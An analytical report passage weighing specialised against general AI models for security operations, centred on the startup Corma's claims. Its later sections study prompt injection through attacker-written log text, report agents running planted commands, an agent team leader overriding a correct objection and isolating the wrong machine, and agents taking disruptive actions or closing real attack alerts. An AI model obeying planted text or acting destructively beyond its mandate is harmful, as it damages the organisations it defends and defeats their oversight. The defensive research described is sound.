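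This is good evidence for controlling a model but not for specialising one, because GLM-5.2 is a general model. It also isn't an especially strong investigator. In the tests by Kassianik and colleagues, it earned 68.2% of the points on the Splunk questions, compared with 93.9% for Claude Opus 4.8, which may have remembered some of the answers. GLM-5.2 was still more useful to Hugging Face than a stronger model that its provider had blocked.

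Specialisation could help by letting a smaller model do the work. GLM-5.2 has about 753 billion parameters, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). At one byte per parameter, it needs 753 gigabytes of memory just to load, or ten chips with 80 gigabytes each. An AI platform has that hardware, but a regional hospital probably doesn't. An eight-billion-parameter model would fit on one chip. If specialised training made a model of that size good enough at investigation, many more organisations could keep their telemetry in-house.

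Attackers benefit from open weights too. A security consultant told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing in June how easily they could get around GLM-5.2's restrictions (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). Corma avoids this problem by keeping its model private.

It is unclear how often refusals hinder defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had faced high refusal rates. In the tests by Kassianik and colleagues, refusals were common on attack tasks and rare on defence tasks. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts at the hacking puzzles, but refusals affected only five of its 93 attempts at the Splunk questions. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 of the puzzle attempts and none of the defensive ones. Hugging Face had sent large volumes of live attack commands, which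 probably look more like hacking to a filter than an agent's searches through old logs do.

AI developers have since offered vetted defenders easier access to their models. On the day Corma launched, OpenAI introduced two levels of access for approved users. Daybreak Blue provides GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters that screen security requests, for work such as malware analysis and incident response. Daybreak Red provides GPT-5.6-Cyber for people who look for flaws and test exploits.

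OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to 95.0% of a set of advanced hacking requests, compared with 2.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue. The requests were for things like ways past a login system or chains of exploits, which an analyst reading logs seldom needs, so the 2.0% figure doesn't mean Blue is nearly useless.

Easier access does not solve the privacy problem that Hugging Face avoided, because a company using Daybreak still sends its data to OpenAI. OpenAI warned in April that its more permissive models might come with limits on zero data retention, because it can't see what users are doing when it keeps none of their data. A bank may therefore have to choose between a model that answers its questions and a provider that stores nothing. It could avoid that choice by hosting a model itself, whether specialised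 or general.

### Results from direct comparisons

Researchers have compared specialised and general models on several security tasks, but only some of these involve telemetry.

The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) tests Cisco's reasoning model on CTIBench-RCM, in which a model must name the type of programming weakness behind a software flaw from the flaw's description. *Sigma-Hunter* (2026) compares models at writing Sigma detection rules. NVIDIA compared the system it built with CrowdStrike to one that used a leading general model, counting how many of each system's rules caught attacks they had not been written for. *CT0* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) tests whether a small security model from Alias Robotics can answer questions about an incident by searching telemetry.

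| Specialised model or system | Task | Its result | Result for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning | Naming the weakness behind a flaw | 75.3% | 71.2% (GPT-OSS-120B) |
| Sigma-Hunter-Mistral | Writing detection rules | 8.17 points | 7.88 points (best general model tested) |
| CrowdStrike and NVIDIA's system | Writing rules that catch new attacks | 45% of rules | 29% of rules (leading general model's system) |
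| alias3-micro | Answering questions about an incident | 31.0% | 29.8% (same model before security training) |

The specialised model scored higher in each of these comparisons, but mostly by a small margin. Cisco's result is impressive for a model of its size, because GPT-OSS-120B has 15 times as many parameters. Security training also made a large difference, as Cisco's model scored 22 percentage points higher than the model it was built on. On a multiple-choice test of security knowledge, however, GPT-OSS-120B scored 71.4%, slightly ahead of Cisco's 69.1%.

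*Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) reports similar results for a different family of models, CyberPal 2.0. The largest, with 20 billion parameters, beat Google's Sec-Gemini at naming weaknesses and came second to it on the multiple-choice test, ahead of OpenAI's o1. So a small model can learn a great deal about security from text, but that does not make it good at finding an intruder in a log.

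Training improved Sigma-Hunter far more than its lead over general models suggests. The seven-billion-parameter model scored only 4.61 before training, but afterwards it could compete with much larger models. A company can also run it on a machine with no internet connection. However, the score measures how well the rules are written, not how many attacks they catch.

NVIDIA counted the attacks each system's rules caught, but its sample was small. Five of the specialised system's 11 rules caught a new attack, against ten of 35 from the general model's system. The gap of 17 percentage points is about as large as its standard error, so chance could easily explain it. The general model's system also produced twice as many useful rules in total. But the specialised system's rules each caught more attacks on average, and three of them passed a final quality review, while none of the general model's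 did.

The result for alias3-micro is the most discouraging for specialisation. All the percentages are consistent with a test of 84 questions, in which case it beat the untrained model by a single question. Both models did much worse on a second version with rawer telemetry, scoring 11.9% and 10.7%. An 800-billion-parameter model from the same company scored 72.6% on the first version and 39.3% on the second. Size seems to have mattered far more than security training here, although Mayoral-Vilches did not design the small model mainly for investigating incidents.

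CrowdStrike makes larger claims for Blue Solano. According to an NVIDIA post, CrowdStrike says the model is 13% more accurate than the best closed general model it tested and costs 97% less. NVIDIA puts the saving at 99% in another post. Both figures come from CrowdStrike's internal tests, and neither post describes the tasks. CrowdStrike has been a little more specific about an older model, which it tuned to translate plain English into its own query language. It says 96% of that model's queries were valid, a higher share than for the closed models it tested, though a valid query can still search for the wrong thing.

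### Attacks that the model has not seen

A specialised model may perform badly on attacks that were not in its training data. Canale (2026) tested this in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, using a simulated company with 35 sources of logs and 26 types of attack. He trained a four-billion-parameter model on past alerts, labelled with the correct verdicts, to close false alarms before they reached an analyst. The model wrongly closed 36% of the alerts raised by types of attack that were missing from its training data.

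Canale trained the model further with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct decisions, and repeated this six times. The share of wrongly closed alerts rose every time, to between 43% and 86%. When he instead gave the model a second round of training on past verdicts, the share fell to 13%.

Corma should be able to address this finding, since Sequoia describes large-scale reinforcement learning as central to Corma's method. Corma's simulated networks may be much more varied than Canale's, and self-play, if Corma uses it, could add new attacks. But reinforcement learning can evidently make a defender worse against unfamiliar attacks. A test of Corma's model would have to include attacks that its developers kept out of training.

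### General models keep improving

A specialised model also has to stay ahead of general models that improve every few months, and its lead can be short. In an OpenAI test where an agent has to find and report flaws in a program, the general model GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised model that OpenAI had released only in May. GPT-5.6 Sol also did better than its own specialised version, GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI attributes that result to GPT-5.6-Cyber's shorter and less detailed reports.

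Part of the explanation is that OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, not to be much more capable, according to its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). GPT-5.6-Cyber is a better test of specialisation because OpenAI trained it for particular skills. It beat the general model GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, which tests turning known flaws into working exploits, but lost to it on ExploitBench, a harder test of the same kind. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, another general model, which scored 100% on ExploitBench, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

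These tests all involve code, where general models are strongest, so they may be weak evidence of how models perform on telemetry. OpenAI's advice to customers is more relevant. The company sells both kinds of model and recommends the general one to most defenders, including those who investigate incidents.

Open-weight models are catching up as well. Montenegro cites an estimate by the British and American government AI institutes that the best ones trail the leading closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months a year earlier. That would help Corma if it builds on open-weight models, because it could repeat its telemetry training on each new one. Training from scratch would make its model most original but also hardest to keep up to date, because Corma would have to pay for every improvement in general reasoning itself.

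### Model or harness?

Ambuj Kumar, chief executive of Corma's rival Simbian, says defenders need a sophisticated harness around an existing model rather than a new model. He told Williams that Simbian achieves 95% accuracy at its customers with this approach. In Simbian's own test, the best general model with a simple harness found 46% of the evidence per tactic.

Those two figures measure different things, and the 95% is almost impossible to interpret because Simbian has not said what it measures. As with LogBERT, high accuracy can hide missed attacks. If 50 of a SOC's 1,000 alerts came from real attacks, a system that closed all 1,000 would be 95% accurate but miss every attack. Simbian also has the opposite bias to Corma, because it sells a harness.

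Better evidence comes from tests in which researchers changed what surrounds the model. In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026), general models searching web applications found 4% to 8% of the flaws present. Agents that followed a structured testing method found more than half of the flaws in each family. The paper uses this result to argue for foundation models built for security. But much of the gain seems to have come from the method, which a harness can provide to any model.

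Canale found a similar effect in the handling of alerts. By itself, a language model removed 90% of the false alarms it saw, but it also dismissed 31% to 44% of the attacks. He then added fixed rules that decided in advance what the model could do:

- Alerts with a very high risk score went straight to an analyst, without the model seeing them.
- The model, Gemini 4, could close any other alert only if it was at least 90% confident that the activity was harmless.

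In three simulated companies, Gemini 4 made the final decision on 25 attacks and dismissed none. In three new companies, it dismissed four attacks. The whole system, including the software that raised the alerts, found 61% of attacks in the first three companies, with about six false alarms a day. It found only 17% of attacks of the types that Canale had left out when tuning the system. A harness can evidently become too closely fitted to familiar attacks.

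NVIDIA's work shows why it is difficult to separate the effect of a specialised model from that of its harness. With a general model and a standard harness, 16.5% of the detection rules caught the recorded attack, compared with 41.9% when NVIDIA added a specialised model and improved the harness. NVIDIA acknowledges that it changed both at once. The missing experiment is the general model in the improved harness. If that combination had scored 38%, the specialised model would have added only about four percentage points, but if it had scored 20%, the model would account for most of the gain.

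Corma has not published any head-to-head results. It says its agents "outperform agents built on other models", and Sequoia Capital says the training produces better defensive skills than general models have, but neither gives a score, a task or the name of a model that lost. Because Corma's claim compares agents, the whole advantage could come from its harness rather than its model. Corma could test this by running Claude or GPT in the same harness, and it may already have done so.

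## What do the results reported from customers show?

Corma cites results from its customers as evidence that its agents work. In August it said that early deployments had cut threat response times by more than 94%, expanded security coverage by 15 times, and uncovered attack campaigns that would otherwise have stayed hidden. In one such campaign, according to Sequoia Capital, Corma's agents found an intruder within their first hour at a customer whose own team had missed the intruder for 52 days.

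Neither company says how many customers the figures cover. Forlini attributed the 94% figure to Corma. The agents had been running for only six weeks when she reported it, so any before-and-after comparison had at most six weeks of data from after they started.

### Response times cut by more than 94%

Corma has not given the starting time for the 94% cut, or said whether 94% is an average across customers or the best result at one of them. The starting time matters because a cut from 10 hours to 36 minutes could stop an intruder from reaching the payroll machine, while a cut from 10 minutes to 36 seconds would often make little difference.

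The figure also depends on when the clock starts and stops. Casoria, Araldo and colleagues (2026), in *From Hype to ROI*, point out that no single standard governs how SOCs measure their performance. They take three time measures from a framework that many SOCs use:

- **Time to pick up** runs from the detection of an alert to the start of triage.
- **Time to analyse** runs from the start of the analysis to its end.
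- **Time to respond** runs from the identification of an incident to its handover to the incident response team.

None of these three times includes the time before a tool raises an alert or the time to remove the intruder after the handover. Corma's "threat response times" could mean any of the three, their total or something else.

Much of the time taken to handle an alert may be spent waiting. Suppose an alert arrives in the evening, sits in the queue for nine and a half hours, and then takes an analyst half an hour to investigate. An agent that works at the analyst's speed but starts at once would cut the total from 10 hours to 30 minutes, or by 95%. This would help the company a great deal, but a night shift or an agent built on a general model could achieve the same reduction.

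An average can also improve while a SOC misses more attacks. For example, a SOC might receive 1,000 alerts, of which 990 are harmless and take an hour each, and ten come from attacks and take ten hours each. The average is about 65 minutes. The company then installs an agent that takes three minutes to close any alert it classifies as harmless. Analysts handle the rest as slowly as before.

| What happens to the ten attacks | Average time per alert | Reduction |
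|---|---|---|
| Analysts investigate all ten | 9 minutes | 86% |
| The agent wrongly closes five | 6 minutes | 91% |
| The agent wrongly closes all ten | 3 minutes | 95% |

An agent that misses every attack produces the best figure. In a laboratory test reported in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026), five common agent designs each missed at least 40.4% of attack alerts, often closing them after a search returned nothing. Corma may have kept harmless alerts out of the average by counting only confirmed threats, but that would also leave out missed intrusions, because they are never confirmed.

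Intruders' speed gives a better idea of how fast a response has to be. CrowdStrike's yearly threat report (2026) measures breakout time, the period between an intruder's first access and their move to another machine. For criminal groups it averaged 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest took 27 seconds. A 94% cut would bring a company's response below 29 minutes only if it had previously taken less than about eight hours. To beat the fastest intruder, the response would have had to take less than seven and a half minutes before the cut. Even this comparison favours the defender, because breakout time is measured from the break-in, whereas a SOC usually measures its response from an alert.

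Mandiant, Google's incident response business, reports a similar change. Some criminals specialise in breaking in and then hand their access to another group, which may steal data or lock the company's files for ransom. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median time before this handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. People can't respond in 22 seconds, so companies have good reason to automate their first response, whether or not the model behind it is specialised.

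### Coverage expanded 15 times

"Coverage" has no standard unit. It could mean the number of machines a SOC watches, the alerts it investigates, the hours it works or the attack methods it has rules to detect. Corma says only that the expansion was "across different security functions".

Some of these meanings are unlikely. A share can't exceed 100%, so it can grow 15-fold only if it starts below 7%. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) cites an estimate that SOCs leave as many as 67% of incidents unresolved. A SOC that resolved the other third could at most triple its coverage. If coverage means working hours, a SOC that went from 40 hours a week to around the clock would increase it only 4.2 times.

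Coverage can grow much more when it is measured as a count with no upper limit. If a team used agents to go from two threat hunts a month to 30, its coverage would be 15 times larger even if the extra hunts found nothing.

The figure may also be the 94% claim in another form, not a separate result. If each response takes 6% of the earlier time, the same team can handle almost 17 times as many cases.

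### An intrusion missed for 52 days

The intruder at Corma's customer stayed hidden for 52 days, which is long but not exceptional. Kutscher puts the median dwell time in Mandiant's 2025 investigations at 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) adds that intrusions using a backdoor called BRICKSTORM lasted 393 days on average.

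These figures cover only intrusions that somebody found and Mandiant investigated. Nobody can measure the dwell time of an intruder who is still hidden, so the true figures are probably higher.

The customer's team may not have been especially bad, either. Organisations found the first evidence of an intrusion themselves in only 52% of Mandiant's cases. Outsiders told them in 34%, and the attackers told them in the other 14%, for example by demanding a ransom. An agent that reliably found intruders the staff had missed would be very useful.

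But one success is little evidence of reliability. Sequoia does not say how many other networks the agents searched without finding anything, how many false alarms they raised in that first hour, or how anyone worked out that the intruder had been there for 52 days.

The most important missing detail is whether the customer's existing tools had already raised an alert. If they had, and the alert was sitting unread in a queue, any agent that read the queue might have found the intruder. If there was no alert, Corma's agents succeeded at open threat hunting, the task at which general models have done worst in published tests. That would be much stronger evidence for a specialised model.

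Any newcomer also has an advantage over a team that has grown used to its network. A consultant who spent a day searching the same telemetry, or an agent built on Claude or GPT, might also have found the intruder.

Sequoia says that the agents found and removed the intruder within the hour. The removal is harder to verify than the discovery, because a second way back in, like the spare cloud key in the accountant's case, is easy to overlook. The customer would have needed to watch its network for weeks afterwards to be reasonably sure the intruder was gone.

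Corma says that such campaigns would otherwise have gone undetected. Nobody can check this at a single company, because nobody can observe what would have happened there without the agents. Checking it requires a comparison with similar teams that did not have the agents.

### Measured effects of AI on analysts

Several researchers have made such comparisons, though not with Corma's agents. Most of the evidence comes from randomised trials, in which researchers choose at random who gets the AI, so the analysts with AI are unlikely to have been better to begin with.

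Microsoft's *Speed, Accuracy and Sentiment* describes a trial with 147 experienced security professionals, some of whom received its AI assistant, Copilot for Security. Microsoft reported in 2024 that those with the assistant were 22% faster and 7% more accurate. The trial took place in a test environment. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Microsoft Copilot for Security*, by Edelman, Bono and colleagues, describes its four tasks, which included summarising an incident and analysing a script.

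The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry body, tested an agent from the security company Dropzone AI with 148 participants. Each investigated two simulated alerts, and those with the agent finished 45% faster on one and 61% faster on the other. The alliance also said they were 22% and 29% more accurate. But Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives accuracy rates of 97% against 86% for one alert and 85% against 81% for the other. Those are relative gains of 13% and 5%, so the 22% and 29% figures must come from a different way of scoring accuracy.

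The largest gain comes from Microsoft's trial of an agent that sorts emails that employees reported as suspicious. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, divided 167 analysts into three groups and gave each analyst 25 emails. The first group worked without the agent. The second saw the emails in the agent's order, with likely malicious ones first, but did not know about the agent. The third also saw the agent's verdicts and reasons.

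Bono calculated that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, or spent 85% less time per malicious email found. About 83% of the gain came from a rule that analysts look only at emails the agent classifies as malicious, which removes most of their work when few emails are malicious.

The rule is safe only if the agent rarely overlooks a malicious email. The agent made no mistakes on the 93 emails in Bono's collection, and he assumed the same accuracy when he calculated the 6.5-times gain. The gain fell to 3.1 times when he assumed that the agent found 80% of malicious emails, that 80% of its warnings were correct, and that a fifth of all emails were malicious.

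Bono also planted mistakes in the agent's labels, marking some malicious emails as harmless. Analysts who saw these labels missed 46% of those emails, while analysts without the agent missed 17%. He concludes that there is little point in having people review what the agent has cleared. The result is also a reason to distrust human review as a safeguard against the agent's mistakes.

### AI in working SOCs

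Two studies followed the use of AI in live SOCs, where interruptions, unfamiliar tools and colleagues who prefer their usual way of working can all reduce its benefit. Trials with prepared tasks leave out these factors.

Bono and colleagues compared 89 organisations that had adopted Microsoft's assistant with 88 similar ones that had not. They used data on 95,522 incidents between March and August 2024, and measured the time from when an analyst first opened an incident until someone marked it as resolved. The two groups showed no statistically significant difference in the first two months after adoption, but in the third month adopters resolved incidents about 30% faster. Corma announced its 94% after six weeks, by which point the adopters in this study had no measurable gain. However, an agent that works by itself may need less time to show results than an assistant that analysts must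 learn to use.

The 30% estimate also has weaknesses. The organisations chose whether to adopt the assistant, and some may have hired more analysts at the same time. The researchers also excluded incidents that took more than 12 hours to resolve, which probably include many of the hardest. When they raised the limit to two days, the estimate was similar, at about 32%, but less statistically certain.

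In *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), Banstola, Irving and colleagues studied an agent in a university's security operations centre for 14 months. Two of the researchers worked there as analysts and helped build the agent, which gathers evidence and drafts a report but can't change anything on the network. In the last four months of the study, they offered it to experienced colleagues, who used it on 108 tickets. The researchers estimate that it saved the three most frequent users 30% to 50% of their time.

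That estimate compares measured times with how long the analysts remembered tickets taking by hand. One analyst closed tickets in a median of 7.6 minutes, compared with about 15 remembered. Another took 20.6 minutes, which is longer than the 8 minutes remembered for routine tickets and near the low end of the 20 to 30 remembered for complex ones. The measured times include interruptions, so the actual work took less time.

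Analysts used at least part of the agent's text in 91% of their reports, but their verdict matched the agent's in only 67%. The agent was often unsure about activity that the analysts recognised as normal, such as students using a common service to disguise their connections. Nobody independently checked whether the final verdicts were right. As in Microsoft's live study, the researchers measured speed but not how many attacks the SOC missed.

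| Study | Comparison | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 147 professionals, randomised | 22% faster |
| Cloud Security Alliance | 148 participants, randomised | 45% and 61% faster |
| Bono | 167 analysts, randomised | 85% less time per malicious email found |
| Bono and colleagues | 177 organisations, matched | 30% less time per incident in the third month |
| Banstola and colleagues | Three analysts, compared with their own estimates | 30% to 50% less time per ticket |
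| Corma | Not disclosed | More than 94% less response time |

Microsoft sells the products in three of these studies, and Dropzone AI took part in a fourth, so even the measured evidence comes mostly from vendors. Users report similar gains in surveys. Prophet Security, another vendor of AI for SOCs, found in its survey *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (2026) that 72% of teams using AI said it had cut investigation time by at least a quarter.

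Corma's figure is far above most of these but could still be true. In most of the studies, a person still did the work or checked it, which limits how much time AI can save. Corma's agents are supposed to handle a case from start to finish, with a person at most confirming the last step. Bono's 85% also came mainly from removing people from part of the work.

Casoria and colleagues simulated the costs and savings of using language models in a security operations centre (SOC) and found that most combinations of model and price lost money. With the most accurate models, a SOC could be confident of a profit only if setting up the system cost no more than about 10% of its yearly running costs. If those models worked without supervision, the limit rose to between 80% and 90%. Large savings therefore require an agent that can work unsupervised, and Corma has not published the accuracy figures needed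 to justify using its agent that way.

### A trial that would test Corma's claims

Corma could run a fair trial with companies from the waitlist it says it has. It could choose 20, pair those of similar size and industry, and draw lots to decide which company in each pair gets Corma's agents immediately and which gets them six months later. This would avoid the main weakness of Microsoft's live study, because every company in the trial would have wanted the product.

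Independent testers would then plant harmless intrusions in all 20 networks. In some, they would move to a second machine within half an hour, like the criminals in CrowdStrike's figures. In others, they would create a scheduled task or a spare cloud key and then do nothing for months. Neither Corma nor the security teams would know the dates, the methods or the number of intrusions. A few executives at each company would know, so they could stop a team from shutting down a factory because of a test. Mandiant already advises companies to run realistic attacks on themselves and measure how long their teams take to detect and respond.

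The number of intrusions matters. Suppose the teams with agents find 70% of them and the teams without find 40%. The standard error of the difference is:

**standard error = √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ n + 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ n)**

Here n is the number of intrusions in each group. With ten per group, the standard error is 21 percentage points, so chance could easily explain a 30-point gap. With 40 per group, or four at each company, the standard error is 11 points, and the gap would be fairly convincing. Intrusions at the same company are similar in how hard they are to find, so adding companies would help more than planting extra intrusions at each.

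Six months would be long enough for a quiet intruder to go undetected for the 122 days that Mandiant reports for espionage. It would also give the security teams time to get used to the agents, which seems to have taken Microsoft's customers about three months.

Before the trial starts, Corma and the companies would have to agree on what to count:

- **Intrusions found.** This is recall by intrusion, with results for fast and quiet intruders reported separately.
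- **Time.** One clock would run from the planting of an intrusion to its detection, and another from detection to containment. An intrusion that nobody found would count as undetected until the end of the trial, so that missing it could not improve the average.
- **False alarms.** These would include every harmless account or machine that an agent or analyst cut off, because, as *OpenSec* (2026) points out, an agent can classify alerts well and still act on the harmless ones.
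- **Coverage.** Any unit would do, as long as both groups used it from the start.
- **Analysts' hours.** A team that finds more intrusions by working twice as long has not become more productive.

To show whether the agents also need Corma's model, the trial would have to include a third group of companies using the same harness with a general model.

Such a trial would be expensive but not unreasonable, since companies already pay testers to attack their networks. If each planted intrusion cost $20,000, the 80 in the first two groups would cost $1.6 million, less than 1% of the $185 million Corma has raised.

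## What can go wrong when AI agents defend a network?

An agent that can block an intruder within seconds can also block access to a hospital's patient records by mistake, just as quickly. Companies can reduce this risk by requiring a person to approve the agent's actions, but the intruder can keep working while the agent waits. Very large cuts in response time, like the 94% that Corma reports, probably require agents that seldom wait for approval.

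### Acting alone or asking first

Suppose a hospital group's SOC receives 2,000 alerts a day. Its agent responds to 1% of them by isolating a machine from the network, and is wrong one time in ten. That makes 20 isolations a day, two of them mistaken, or about 730 mistaken isolations a year. Most would affect laptops, whose users would lose an hour or two of work. But sooner or later the agent would isolate the server that holds the drug records or the one that takes payments. To isolate only one machine by mistake each month, the agent could be wrong only once in 600 isolations.

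Approving all 20 isolations would take an analyst little more than three hours a day, at ten minutes each. The delay matters more, particularly at night. Canale measured this trade-off with 73 attacks on his simulated company. When a person reviewed every alert, the SOC contained 32 attacks in a median of 28.7 minutes. He then let the system isolate anything that a language model judged malicious with at least 80% confidence. The median fell to 8.9 minutes, and people reviewed six alerts a day instead of 76. But the SOC contained only 17 attacks, partly because the model closed alerts about real attacks. Two of the system's 16 daily actions hit harmless activity, a slightly higher error rate than in the hospital example.

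The human delays came from a simulated work schedule, so real analysts may be faster or slower. Still, 28.7 minutes is almost exactly the average time criminal groups took to reach a second machine, according to CrowdStrike. The automatic system would beat an average group, but neither it nor the system with human delays would beat the fastest, which took 27 seconds.

Whether the agent should wait depends on which machine it wants to isolate. Let W be the harm from a wrongful isolation, D the extra harm that a real intruder does during the wait, and p the probability that there is an intruder. If the person would always decide correctly, the agent should act at once when:

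**p × D > (1 − p) × W, or p > W ÷ (W + D)**

Suppose an intruder would do $10,000 of extra harm during the wait:

| Machine | Harm from a wrongful isolation | Act at once if the probability of an intruder is above |
|---|---|---|
| Accountant's laptop | $500 | 4.8% |
| Payment server | $200,000 | 95.2% |

An agent that is right nine times in ten should therefore isolate the laptop immediately but ask about the payment server.

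This rule needs a reliable estimate of the probability, which language models often fail to provide. The small models that Canale trained gave every answer a confidence of 90%. In his response test, raising the required confidence from 80% to 95% reduced wrongful actions only from 2 to 1.3 a day.

Approval is also useful only if the person giving it can judge the action. In *SecODD*, Kang, Yun and Choi (2026) propose measuring human oversight as the probability that a qualified person can override an action within a set time, and add that the person must be able to understand the action. The security chief who stopped an attack from his watch could respond quickly but had little information to judge by. If someone in that position approves every request, the approval step delays the response without protecting the company.

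*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found that attacking agents generally have more autonomy than defending agents, which often need human approval.

### Isolating the wrong machine

Kang and colleagues describe an invented case in which an agent sees a critical server renaming large numbers of files, as ransomware does when it locks a company's data. The agent cuts the server off, ends its sessions and freezes an account it uses. It has read the logs sensibly but does not know that the company approved a large data migration, so it takes down a service that customers depend on.

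The proposed remedy is adapted from rules for self-driving cars, which limit the conditions in which a car may drive itself. A company would declare in advance which machines an agent may act on, at what times, with what kinds of data and by what means. During a migration, for example, the agent could only give advice. This works only if someone keeps the declaration up to date. In the invented case, staff could have overridden the agent and restored the server, but nobody had told the system about the migration.

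Containment has also gone wrong in tests. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* describes an early version of a defender that could block a machine's connections to the rest of the network. This stopped the machine from sending alerts to the SOC, so the defender could no longer detect what was happening on it. The researchers also had to drop an action that removed user accounts, because the attacker mostly took over the main administrator account, and a machine breaks without it.

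A second agent cannot always correct such mistakes. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes a team of AI agents whose leader isolated the wrong machine while responding to an intrusion. Another agent identified the right machine and objected, but the leader refused to change its decision, and the final record still named the wrong one. A checking agent needs the power to stop an action, or at least to call in a person.

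*SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a design in which the agent may take only reversible actions by itself, such as ending a login session. A person must authorise permanent ones, such as wiping data. Each proposed action comes with a script for undoing it, and the system first tries the action on a copy of the network to catch mistakes such as isolating the only server that other machines use to look up addresses.

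These precautions are sensible, but a reversible action can still do permanent harm. If an agent disconnects a hospital server, it could delay a patient's treatment, and the harm from that delay could remain even if staff can reconnect the server with one click. The limits on an agent should therefore also depend on what each machine is used for.

### One fault at many companies

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, Microsoft estimated. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed procedures. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. The outage involved no attacker or AI agent, but it showed how much damage a trusted tool can do when thousands of companies install the same faulty update.

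An AI model could spread a mistake in the same way. If Corma sent every customer a new version that mistook a common backup program for ransomware, agents at many companies might isolate their backup servers on the same night. If the new version instead overlooked one method of attack, nothing would crash and the fault could remain for months.

The usual safeguard is to give an update to a few customers first, compare it with the old version and keep the old version ready. CrowdStrike promised such staged releases after the outage. With a security model, however, customers who get the update last wait longer for protection against a new attack. Sequoia Capital argues that the company that protects customers fastest against a new threat will win, which could tempt Corma to shorten the tests.

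### Text written by attackers

Anyone who visits a company's website or sends it an email chooses some of the text that ends up in its logs. A language model receives both its instructions and the logs as text, and may confuse the two. An attacker can exploit this by writing text meant to mislead the model, an attack called prompt injection. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies in four other countries, gives the example of a phishing email that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malicious software.

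Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, added misleading text to artificial logs and gave them to GPT-4o mini. They averaged the results over several kinds of text:

| Task | Misled without safeguards | Misled with the strongest safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying a log entry | 21% | 12% |
| Summarising an incident | 38% | 16% |
| Recommending a response | 21% | 8% |

The misled summaries mostly left the attack out or played it down. They rarely called it harmless, so software that looked only for that claim would have missed nearly all of them. GPT-4o mini is a small, old model, and newer ones may do better.

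An agent that can run commands is more dangerous than one that only writes summaries. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) tested eight models as agents that investigate faults in cloud systems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate of running the exact command an attacker had planted, at 0% of trials, and Llama 3.3 70B had the highest, at 86.2%. When Shah told the agents to investigate but change nothing, the rate fell below 2% for every model except Llama, which still ran the command in 30% of trials.

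Three detection filters, including ones from Microsoft and Google, each caught at most one of the 32 planted texts. Shah therefore recommends restricting what agents can do and requiring a person to approve changes. Those limits are useful even when no attacker is involved, because Claude Opus 4.6 ran commands that Shah classed as dangerous in 18% of the trials with harmless logs.

Results like these depend heavily on how researchers define a successful attack. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) re-examined a test that counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used a certain tool, regardless of what the agent did with it. That method gave a success rate of 21.7%, but the true rate was 1.2%. Shah avoids this mistake in the main figures by counting only exact copies of the planted command.

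An attacker who can retry does better than one who tries once. Canale let an attacking model see whether an alert had been closed and then try again. Of the attacks that the small model Gemini 3.1 flash-lite had not already dismissed, it dismissed 22% after the first attempt and 56% within eight attempts. Fixed limits on which alerts the model could close reduced the 56% to 30%. Gemini 4 dismissed 17% after one attempt, and that share did not rise within four attempts.

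Canale's complete system resisted manipulation better. The attacker tried to hide seven attacks and failed each time. Gemini 4 closed the targeted alert in two cases, but each of those attacks had also raised another alert that the attacker could not influence. An agent should therefore not close a case based on text that an outsider could have written. Corma has not published any test of how its model handles such text.

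### Access and private data

To deal with the intruder in the accountant's case, an agent would need to read login records, reset passwords, isolate machines and revoke cloud keys. Anyone who took control of the agent could do the same, and might be mistaken for a defender. In 2025 an attacker hid instructions in an extension for Amazon Q, an AI assistant for programmers. According to Shah, the instructions were to delete stored data, servers and user accounts.

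Many companies would struggle to stop a hijacked agent. In a survey of 933 cybersecurity decision-makers reported by Montenegro, about 56% said their organisation had policies on AI use but lacked the technical means to detect or contain a compromised agent acting at machine speed.

The standard safeguard is to give each agent only the access it needs. One agent could read logs but change nothing, another could isolate laptops but not servers, and none could reset every password in the company. This makes a hijacked agent less dangerous, but the agents then have to pass work to one another, which removes some of the benefit of having one agent handle a case from start to finish.

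Even an agent with read-only access sees a lot of private information. Logs can show when employees work, where they sign in and which websites they visit. In a hospital, they can show who opened a patient's file. A security agent has to read some of this to do its job, but its supplier does not have to train models on it. A model can memorise parts of its training data and might reveal one customer's information to another. Deleting the original log does not remove what the model has learned from it.

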